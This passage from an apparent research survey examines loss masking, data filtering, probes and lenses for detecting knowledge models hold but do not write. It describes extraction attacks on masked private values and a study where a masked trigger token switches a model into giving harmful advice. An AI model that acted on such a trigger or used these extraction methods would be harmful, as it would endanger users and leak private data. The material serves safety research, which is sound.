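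Little in the surrounding text depends on the exact characters of private data such as account numbers. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) used a public model to find such data automatically, and masked short stretches of text to which the model gave a low probability. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on code containing 100 invented private values, each appearing in 100 conversations. An attacker who knew roughly three quarters of a value and drew 128 samples could recover the rest in 66.3% of cases without masking and 2.3% with the strictest masking. For a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, pretrained on similar code, the rates were 97% and 2%.

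The attacker's prompt has only one right continuation, so competition from other words can't explain the low rates as easily as it can for the authors' names. The masked models had probably not stored the values in a form they could use to complete the prompt. The study did not test whether the models would recognise a masked value on reading it again. Tyagi and colleagues warn that a model could still learn private information through context or repeated exposure.

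Repetition also affects which masks work. When Tyagi and colleagues masked the same number of tokens at random, the attacker still recovered 66% to 80% of the values, probably because different copies of a value leave different tokens exposed, so the model can learn the whole value by combining them. Goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this by choosing which tokens to mask with a fixed function of the preceding tokens, so repeated passages have the same gaps. It reduced extraction in these experiments, but it also substantially reduced coding performance because it selects tokens without regard to their content.

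A masked token can still have a substantial effect on the model. Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10% of the tokens in training texts with wrong tokens that were plausible according to another language model. In one condition, the model saw the wrong tokens as context but was trained to predict the right ones. In the other, it saw the correct context but was trained to predict the wrong tokens. Wrong context harmed the model's predictions on clean text more than wrong targets did.

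They then gave the model the wrong tokens as both inputs and targets, and masked the loss on those tokens. This repaired none of the damage. GPT-2-large ended slightly worse than without the mask, and SmolLM2, another small open model, ended about level. Marking the wrong tokens in the input instead, so that later predictions could take the mark into account, repaired about 40% of the damage in both models. Masking the loss also removed about a tenth of all training targets, which may have done slight harm itself. Still, what these models learned from reading a token clearly mattered, and masking the loss on that token did not prevent them from learning it.

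### A new token that is never a target

The cleanest test of the theory uses a new token that developers add to the vocabulary, because they can mask it everywhere from the start.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new token to a base model with 120 billion parameters. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of invented documents in which AI systems behave badly in a special mode, named by the new token, and well otherwise. Then they fine-tuned it to give dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the token always in the system prompt. They hoped the model would behave badly only when the token was present. They masked the token in the training loss throughout, so the model read it often but was never trained to predict it.

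The model learned to read the token. Under an ordinary system prompt, it gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but had not seen the documents. With the token in the prompt, its rate rose sharply, to about that of the comparison model under the same prompt. A token can therefore control a model's behaviour even if it was never a training target.

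O'Brien and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical version without the mask. The two versions behaved equally well before the harmful fine-tuning, but afterward the unmasked version behaved markedly worse under the ordinary prompt. The researchers say the reason is poorly understood.

One possible reason is that the unmasked model learns to anticipate the token, while nothing trains the masked model to do so. The fine-tuning prompts contained phrases such as "you are an AI assistant in", followed by the token and the word "mode". A model trained to predict the token may partly represent it as soon as it reads "you are an AI assistant", because the token could come next. The ordinary test prompt consists of exactly these words, so it might switch on some of the behaviour by itself. If so, a probe for the token at the end of the ordinary prompt should succeed in the unmasked model and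 fail in the masked one. Another explanation is that the unmasked model sometimes writes the token, which triggers the bad mode. The comparison doesn't report how often this happens, though it would be easy to count.

A model that has never had to write a masked token can evidently still connect it with words that it does write. The documents never used "quarantine" as an ordinary word, although the new token's name contains it. But after reinforcement learning in a related experiment, models described their own state with that word. They may have inferred the word from the token's meaning in the documents, or the connection may come from how the token's vector was initialised. In the fine-tuned model, replacing the token in the system prompt with "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" raised the rate of harmful advice from 21% to between 38% and 51%. The shared wording of the prompts may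 account for part of this increase.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) uses a similar method and also masks its new token, which it places before hazardous sentences in biology texts. During fine-tuning, the model learned to answer hazardous questions when the token came directly before the answer and to refuse them when it did not. Typing the token into the question did not unlock the answers, and Qwen2.5-14B refused slightly more often, 88.8% of the time instead of 86.3%. The model had apparently learned what the token means in one position but not in another. In both methods the harmful content was an ordinary training target, so only the token is something the model reads but never writes.

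### Masking a whole field of knowledge

Rathi and Radford filtered far more text when they compared masked medical tokens with placeholders. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch and used a classifier to find the medical tokens. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the models were still supposed to learn biology.

Filtering was very effective, especially in larger models. The 1.8-billion-parameter model with replaced tokens predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 30. But Rathi and Radford point out that loss on medical text is a poor measure of understanding, because masking acts on it directly. A model could contain a good deal of medical knowledge and still give medical words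 a low probability.

Multiple-choice exams are a better test because the answer is a letter. A model that had learned medicine by reading, and lacked only the ability to produce medical words, could still pick the right option. After training on other multiple-choice questions, the 1.8-billion-parameter filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores outside biology and medicine did not suffer. Problems in the readout rows for medical words therefore can't fully explain the missing knowledge.

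When a question contained medical words, the filtered models used such words in their free-form answers, but almost always wrongly. One wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". For the token-filtered models, the paper reports a tenfold drop in correct answers in its text and a drop of up to twentyfold in a caption. By either figure, the models could write medical words but had little medical knowledge.

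This result differs from that of the study of invented authors, in which masked models learned facts quite well, because the two studies left different things unmasked. Wang and colleagues masked the names and trained on the facts, so the model had to use the names to predict the facts. Rathi and Radford masked the medical facts too. After a sentence about a drug and the disease it treats, the next unmasked words may depend on the text being medical, but they seldom depend on which drug treats which disease. This training therefore encourages a model to represent the topic much more than the details.

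The probe results fit this account. A linear probe separated medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered one, and the small gap closed as the models grew. But probes on the filtered models were clearly worse at distinguishing texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease.

Rathi and Radford instead suggest that the filtered models mainly distinguish tokens they were trained on from tokens they were not. All medical tokens would then look alike because they are all unfamiliar. This is convincing for the models with replaced tokens, which hardly ever saw a specialised medical word, but less so for the masked models, which read such words throughout training. Separate neurology test results for the two kinds of model would help, since a masked model that had learned details by reading should do better than a model that had never read them.

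A masked model might also detect toxic comments by their unfamiliarity, but that alone can't explain the toxicity probe results. The comparison model trained only on harmless Reddit sentences was even less familiar with toxic text, and its probe did worse. The toxicity study has no equivalent of the medical subfields test, such as one that separates threats from insults, so we don't know whether reading taught the model anything finer than the difference between toxic and harmless text.

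### Masking compared with replacement

Neither the masked model nor the replaced model was trained to predict medical tokens, but the masked model received them as input. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned both on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They did the same with an unfiltered model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles hidden states on the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the masked model needed 3 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and the replaced model needed 13 times as many, so the masked model relearned medicine with about a quarter of the data that the replaced model needed.

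The obvious explanation for the factor of four is that reading gave the masked model a head start, though there are at least three others. The masked model already had trained input vectors for medical words, and some of its layers had learned to process medical sentences. The replaced model had to learn to read the words as well as write them.

Classifier errors are the most serious confound. The classifier's labels disagreed with the reference labels for about 11% of tokens, and both kinds of model were trained as normal to predict the medical tokens it missed. The masked model could see the words before a missed token, so it was trained to write medical words in context, while placeholders hid much of that context from the replaced model. Part of the masked model's advantage could therefore come from a small amount of ordinary training in medical writing. Deliberately adding label errors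 would show how much. If missed tokens cause the advantage, the ratio between the amounts of training the two models need for relearning should grow with the error rate.

The placeholders could also have handicapped the replaced model. It learned from medical passages full of gaps, while the papers used for relearning have none. This mismatch probably explains little, because the model showed no noticeable loss on non-medical exams, which also have no gaps.

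The third possibility is that the two models started from different levels. A model that predicts medical text very badly has to improve more to catch up, and the number of tokens this takes doesn't show which part of the improvement was slow. But a worse start doesn't necessarily mean slower relearning, since the RMU model began with a much higher loss than the filtered models and still caught up first.

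An experiment could separate the head start gained by reading from the other explanations. The replaced model would first train for a while on medical text with correct labels and the medical tokens masked, so that it learns to read those tokens without practice in writing them. If it then relearned medicine about as fast as the masked model, reading would be enough to explain the factor of four.

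The comparison with RMU is better evidence of how much the masked model lacked. The RMU model's loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, as expected if most of the knowledge was still there and only had to be reconnected. The filtered models' loss fell more gradually. If the masked model had lacked only a path to the output, its loss should have fallen as steeply as the RMU model's. It apparently had to learn much of the medical knowledge during fine-tuning, which agrees with its exam results.

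We should not read too much into the exact factors, because they measure the data needed to match an unfiltered model completely. The last part of that data may go to learning rare facts, so an early, quick repair of the readout would barely change the total. After whole documents were removed, relearning took only 1.5 times as much data as after RMU, and half as much as after masking. This is surprising if reading is the main thing that speeds up relearning, since removal kept the model from reading those documents at all. The document filter probably left many medical tokens in documents that it classed as non-medical, and the model was trained to predict these like any others. The amount of accidental practice in writing seems to matter at least as much as the opportunity to read.

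### Refusing what the model has not learned

Developers who filter training data sometimes worry that the model will not recognise requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with replaced tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The masked model refused new medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

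These results support the idea that unfamiliar tokens are easy to single out. The replaced model had the least experience of medical words and learned the refusals best. The masked model, which had read the words, behaved much like the model that had also learned to write them. In this respect, reading medical text without being trained to predict it may have left the model closer to a normally trained model than to one with no exposure.

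Work on toxic text suggests the opposite. According to Rathi and Radford, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that models with less toxic text in their pretraining are worse at recognising toxicity and harder to train to respond to it properly. Rathi and Radford see no contradiction, because medical vocabulary is largely new to a model that never trained on medicine, while toxic sentences mostly use common words. To recognise toxic sentences, a model can't rely much on unfamiliar words and has to judge how the words are used.

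The same reasoning should apply when a dangerous subject and a harmless one share a vocabulary. Lee and colleagues trained models to refuse questions about biological hazards and checked whether they still answered ordinary questions about virology. Refusal training alone made Qwen2.5-14B refuse 97 of 166 virology questions. The version that had also learned the hazardous answers, behind its special token, refused 33. They then varied how many of these hazardous answers were correct in training. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. A model may be able to refuse a whole field it knows nothing about, but it seems to need some knowledge of the field to refuse only the hazardous questions.

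It is unclear whether a model can get that knowledge by reading alone. Lee and colleagues used the hazardous answers as training targets, and the work on toxic pretraining data seems, from its summary, to have used no masking. The SLUNG probes suggest that reading is enough for a model to learn to recognise toxic text in general. To test whether reading also makes later training against toxicity easier, one could give the same detoxification training to a masked model, a model trained normally on toxic text, and a model that never saw toxic text.

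## Probing studies: what classifiers find that the output does not show

Apart from Wang and colleagues' toxicity probe, few of the training experiments examined the model's internals. Probing is much more common in research on ordinary models that give wrong answers. Nobody trained these models to withhold information, so their errors are recall failures rather than trained suppression. These errors are still the best-studied cases in which a classifier finds information that the output doesn't show, and anything that can make probe results misleading there could do the same in a suppressed model.

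### Training a probe

To train a probe, researchers run a model on labelled texts and save the hidden state at one layer and one position for each text. A linear probe for a yes-or-no label then learns a weight vector $u$ and an offset $b$, and turns a state $h$ into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u \cdot h + b)}}$$

Many of these studies report AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so unlike accuracy, it does not depend on the offset $b$.

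A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights. With fewer examples than weights, it can almost always fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Researchers therefore penalise large weights during fitting and score the probe on new examples. A high score on new examples shows that something in the states correlates with the label, but further controls are needed to identify it.

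A probe needs to be tested on examples that do not resemble its training examples too closely. Villuri and colleagues tested logical conclusions from 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 topics. A probe trained on a structure in 19 topics might classify the 20th by matching the structure, without detecting whether the conclusion follows. The researchers therefore trained on 29 structures, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. They also chose which layer to probe using only the training structures, because picking the layer with the best test score would inflate the result.

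A control task tests whether a probe could have learned the labels by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These labels are unrelated to the model's training, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In their part-of-speech tests, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

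Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that this control is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. Newer controls often target a particular shortcut instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would help when copied into another run. States from early in the chain help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, leaving position as the only clue. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

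Another baseline uses the same architecture with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using BERT, an older language model, and 100 randomly initialised copies of it. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than the probes on the random copies. Probes can work on a random network because it still passes on a scrambled version of the words, and a word like "awful" is enough to classify many reviews. The test used only 1,000 sentences, so it could have missed a modest difference, and the trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers.

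A text-only baseline takes even less work to run. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into six levels by the kind of thinking they require. The probes identified the level with 90% accuracy, but a classifier using only word statistics reached 73%, and guessing would give 17%. Most of the probes' accuracy above guessing could therefore be reached without the model.

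Some probes are trained to predict whether a model's answer will be correct, but they may only detect how hard the question is. To test this, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes on the states of other models reading the same question. On full test sets, a model's own states were mostly no better than another model's at predicting its success. But models tend to fail on the same questions, which could hide a real difference. When the test covered only questions on which one model succeeded and the other failed, the model's own states were about 5% better for factual questions but no better for mathematics.

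These controls test whether a probe has found something specific to the model. We also need to know whether the output logits already contain the same information, even if the model's chosen answer doesn't show it. For a yes-or-no question, we can check this with just the logit margin (the YES logit minus the NO logit), which we can compute without training or labels. If the margin separates true cases from false ones as well as the probe does, the information has already reached the output.

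### Why decodable information may go unused

A probe can find a direction that predicts a property, but the model's later layers may not use that direction at all. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing properties such as part of speech from BERT's hidden states and measuring how much worse the model predicted words. How well a probe could recover a property did not correlate with how much removing that property hurt word prediction.

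Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found the same kind of gap inside a single probe. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, to find the features that contributed most to a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Only about 12% of these were also among the features that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing features from this overlap flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

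Part of this difference comes from the design, since the researchers chose the overlapping features for their influence on the output. The difference was smaller when they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, at 12.2% against 8.5%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score the most, so a researcher who measured only the probe's score would have concluded that these features were the important ones.

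A probe's failure to recover information doesn't prove that the model isn't using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, the states for the objects influenced the answer, although a probe could barely recover the count from them. In the last layer, a probe easily recovered the count from the same positions, but changing those states had no effect on the answer.

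The distinction between decodable and usable information matters less at the last layer, because a new readout row could express anything that a linear probe finds there at the writing position. Information that a probe finds in a middle layer or at a reading position, however, may be lost before it reaches the readout.

### Answers ranked first and never written

The best-known evidence that models know more than they write comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$ and a function $S$ that scores answers, knowledge is the share of pairs in the right order:

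$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q, \text{correct}) > S(q, \text{wrong})}{\text{number of all correct–wrong pairs}}$$

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), for which they showed the model a proposed answer and asked whether it was correct. They computed their internal score with a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had read the question and the answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher $K$ than every external one.

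The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 responses per question as candidate answers and added the correct answer by hand if it was missing. For example, they asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
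|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

The two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. The probe orders all of them correctly, P(True) five and the writing probability three. (The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counts as an error for P(True).)

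The probe beat the best external score for every model and type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so even without a probe, the models were better at checking answers than at writing them.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not written that answer once in 1,000 samples. The figure fell to 7.2% under stricter conditions, including that no sample was correct in any wording. An answer's absence from 1,000 samples shows that it is rare, not that the model cannot write it, since an answer with a probability of 0.1% would be absent about a third of the time. The probe was also far from reliable, as its top choice was correct for only 32% of questions even with the correct answer always among the candidates.

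For suppressed generation, the probe's position matters most. The probe used the model's state after it had read the proposed answer. The result therefore shows that the model can recognise the answer, but not that it represents the answer at the end of the question, where it would have to start writing. A model that never computes "Volvo Buses" at that position could produce the same result, so the result is as compatible with case 2 as with a problem in the readout. Probing the state at the end of the question could help distinguish the two.

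### A verdict behind one threshold

Villuri and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the model for a verdict instead of a name. In their logic task, each invalid conclusion differs from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". Qwen3-0.6B answers YES all 1,200 times, but a probe separates valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. By itself, this looks like strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

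But the logit margin reaches 0.887, which is why one fitted threshold corrected so many of the answers. Most of the information the probe detects had reached the output, but a constant bias toward YES hid it.

Some of the probe's success comes from plausibility rather than logic, because invalid conclusions often sound less plausible. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still scored 0.817. The premises mattered much more for conclusions that kept the same words and only swapped the roles of two things, where the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

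The offset came largely from the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy depended closely on how far the margins were from the threshold (rank correlation −0.93), while the margins' ranking of the conclusions varied far less. For Qwen3-0.6B, adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the average margin from far above the threshold to almost exactly on it. Accuracy rose to about 82%, but the AUC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mainly recentred the model's answers.

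The gap between probe and margin almost disappeared in larger models:

| Measurement | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when writing freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with one fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

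The threshold did not cause the drop in free writing at 8B. In 113 of the 1,200 cases, the model wrote neither YES nor NO.

Villuri and colleagues generalise these results into three regimes for a model whose answers carry no information about the truth:

| Regime | Margin | Probe | Failure case | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Ranks well | Succeeds | 4, outranked | One fitted threshold |
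| Misalignment | Near chance | Succeeds | 3, misaligned | Needs access to hidden states |
| Absence | Near chance | Near chance | 1, absent | None |

The regimes do not include case 2 as a separate category. A probe would classify it as absence at the writing position and as misalignment at the reading position. This omission matters little for verification, where the prompt already contains the proposed answer and the model only has to compute the verdict. It matters a great deal for a masked name, because the model has to produce the name itself.

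Real models can also fall between the regimes. When Qwen3-0.6B had to follow an ant through only two or three moves, a probe reached 0.704 and the margin reached 0.587. The model had apparently worked out part of the answer, but some of that did not reach the logits. The gap was larger than in the logic task, although the probe found much less information overall.

Probes looked worst when the models wrote the conclusions themselves. Villuri and colleagues had two other language models judge these conclusions, then tried to predict the verdicts. For Qwen3-4B, ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted the verdicts with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so the errors were visible in the text. When the researchers instead labelled answers by matching keywords,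 probes seemed to do better, because the labels depended partly on surface features. Before the model had written anything, four measures of the problem's difficulty beat every probe.

### How far this reaches Gekhman's result

A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. Their $K$ compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score leaves the order unchanged. They also included something very close to the margin test. They asked the model to reply with the letter A for a correct answer and B for an incorrect one, and calculated P(True) from these two logits alone:

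$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_A - \ell_B)}}$$

This always increases with the margin $\ell_A - \ell_B$, so the two rank answers identically. The probe outperformed this ranking, which suggests misalignment more than miscalibration.

The choice of letters is a weakness, however, because Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary labels can ruin the ranking. When "B" meant that a conclusion followed, the AUC of Qwen3-4B's margin fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed. P(True) can't have failed that badly, since it was the best external score, but a milder version of the problem could have made the gap look larger. Asking for "yes" or "no" instead would be an easy way to test this. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores had no training data. A fairer comparison would train a small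 classifier on the same labels to combine the three external scores.

The probe might also have found a preference that the model can express in another format. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that correctness probes mostly detect how much probability the model gives an answer. They trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which one the model preferred in a multiple-choice question. On new science questions, such a probe for Qwen2.5-7B still picked the correct answer 78% of the time. When they instead trained probes on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the model preferred the wrong one, the probes chose correct answers less often than a simple probability baseline did.

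Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly with its most probable response. The model therefore usually preferred the correct answer in each training pair, so the probe could have learned either correctness or preference. It can't simply have learned the probability of writing an answer, because it ranked some answers first that the model never wrote. But a preference that appears only when the model sees the options side by side would fit both studies. Gekhman and colleagues did not test an external score based on such a comparison. If a multiple-choice question ranked their candidates as well as the probe did, much of the hidden knowledge would be available from the output.

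The surface features that worked so well on written conclusions should matter less here, since most wrong answers to these questions are complete names of the right kind. They may still matter somewhat, because the wrong answers in the training pairs came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often and can produce odd text. The probe may have learned partly to favour well-formed names, and the correct answers added by hand would all have been well-formed. Gekhman and colleagues report no text-only baseline that would show how large this effect is.

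With these comparisons added, the average gap would probably be well below 40%, but it is less likely to disappear, because simple features of a name can't show who married whom, and the probe often had to rank one correct answer above many plausible wrong ones.

### What happens when the prompt changes

A behavioural test can check for hidden knowledge without a probe, by testing whether the model can produce the answer under better conditions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which shares three authors with *Inside-Out*, did this for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers tested whether a model had encoded a fact by giving it the original article up to the point where the fact appears, then having it complete the sentence or answer a question. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the article, two of them in the reverse direction.

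The strongest models tested, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts directly. When the models could reason first, the failure rate fell to 11% or 12%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helped them find stored facts rather than guess new ones.

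The definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A few paragraphs of context can also help a model guess. The differences between types of fact are harder to explain this way. Gemini 3 Pro's encoding rate was only 5 points lower for facts from rarely visited pages than for facts from popular ones, but its recall rate was 21 points lower.

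Reverse questions show most clearly the difference between recognising an answer and producing it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, they were generally harder than direct questions when the model had to write the answer, but no harder when it only had to choose from a list. This behavioural result parallels what Gekhman and colleagues found with a probe. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that much apparent hidden knowledge is recall that depends on context. Gekhman and colleagues drew all 1,000 samples from a single prompt, so an answer that never appeared could still be easy to get with another prompt. Rewording the question may not be enough, since *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found no significant effect of phrasing, but recall did depend on the original context, the direction of the question and room to reason.

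*On the Tip of the Tongue* tested a much smaller hint by starting the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. Across 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of at least two tokens. Random first tokens and plausible but wrong ones lowered accuracy.

Some of these errors are clearly case 4. In about two-fifths of the errors by Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, a correct first token was among the model's likely choices, but the model chose another. Supplying the correct first token fixed about half of these errors. It also fixed about two-fifths of the remaining errors, where no correct first token was among the likely choices. In those, the model may not have computed the answer at the writing position until it was given that token.

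A first token also provides a hint about the answer. Anyone who hears that the 1900 Olympics took place in a city beginning with "P" can guess Paris. The researchers therefore compared the correct start with a wrong one that belonged to the same type of answer and that the model found about equally likely. In four models, confidence in the continuation was higher after the correct start for 60% to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is evidence of recognition, but the effect is modest, which suggests that the models corrected some of their errors by guessing from the hint.

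The models could rarely use this recognition on their own. When the researchers had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 first characters and keep the answer it scored highest, accuracy improved only a little, although the candidates included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions. The model was usually more confident after its own wrong start than after the correct one.

The masking experiments included a similar test, with a very different result. In the study by Tyagi and colleagues, the attacker had a much bigger hint than one token but could rarely recover the rest of a private value after the strictest masking. A model with an ordinary recall failure has usually been trained to produce the rest of the answer and needs help only with the start. A masked model has not been trained to produce any part of the string, so it might fail to complete a masked name even if it represents the person well.

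For such a model, comparing how it continues correct and incorrect first tokens could be more informative than counting the names it completes. One could describe an author's books, ask for the author's name, and start the answer with either the correct first token or an equally likely wrong one, then compare the probabilities the model gives to the rest of each name. If the probability were consistently higher for the correct name, this would show that the model can link the description to a name it was never trained to write, even if it wrote something else.

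## Lens studies: reading hidden states through the vocabulary

A probe finds only what its labels describe, so researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. With a lens, researchers instead read off the tokens it scores highest, which requires no labels. This makes lenses useful for finding content that a model represents but does not write. However, lenses usually score tokens with the model's own readout, which may be the part that fails when generation is suppressed.

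### Three lenses

Let $h_\ell$ be the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ the readout matrix. The logit lens treats this state as if it were the last one:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's final normalisation step. The formula assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. This is roughly true near the end of the model, because each layer only adds something to the state it receives. In earlier layers, the top tokens are often fragments with no visible connection to the text.

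The tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Researchers train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the lens match the model's final output as closely as possible, so the tuned lens is used to read a middle layer as an early guess at the next token. This makes it a poor choice for studying suppressed content. If a model almost never writes a word, and the lens ranks that word highly, training lowers the ranking to match the output.

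Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. This one records how much each coordinate of the final hidden state changes when each coordinate of an earlier state changes slightly. The researchers average it over 1,000 short texts, over all positions $t$, and over the same and all later positions $t'$:

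$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right] \qquad\qquad \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Including later positions lets the $J_\ell$ lens detect words that the model might say some time after the current token. Averaging over unrelated texts picks out a general tendency to say a word rather than its use in one context. The lens assumes that this average linear effect fairly describes what the remaining layers do.

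For suppressed content, this construction has one advantage over the tuned lens. It uses the derivative of the final hidden state, not of a word's probability, so a word doesn't drop out of the lens merely because the model rarely writes it. Averaging should also dilute any suppression that happens only in certain contexts. But if the later layers cancel a word in every context, the averaged lens will include that cancellation.

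The researchers compared the three lenses on prompts where the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one prompt, the unspoken concept was "Mars" and the answer was "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments in the first half of the model. The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the model. Across six kinds of prompt, the Jacobian lens recovered the unspoken concept most reliably and the tuned lens least. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of its offset $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

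### Concepts held but not spoken

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers asked it to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top token in the Jacobian lens was "orange" at a range of layers, although the model copied the sentence normally. When they asked it to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". In the last few layers, the lens showed the next piece of the word the model was copying.

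A word could appear in the lens without having any influence on the model. To test this, the researchers swapped one concept for another. Each token has a lens vector, which is its row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. For a source token $s$ and a target token $t$, they put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, read off how much of each the hidden state contains, and exchanged the two amounts:

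$$c = V^{+}h \qquad\qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. This leaves the component of the hidden state orthogonal to the two vectors unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider". Exchanging the "spider" and "ant" coordinates changed the answer from 8 to 6.

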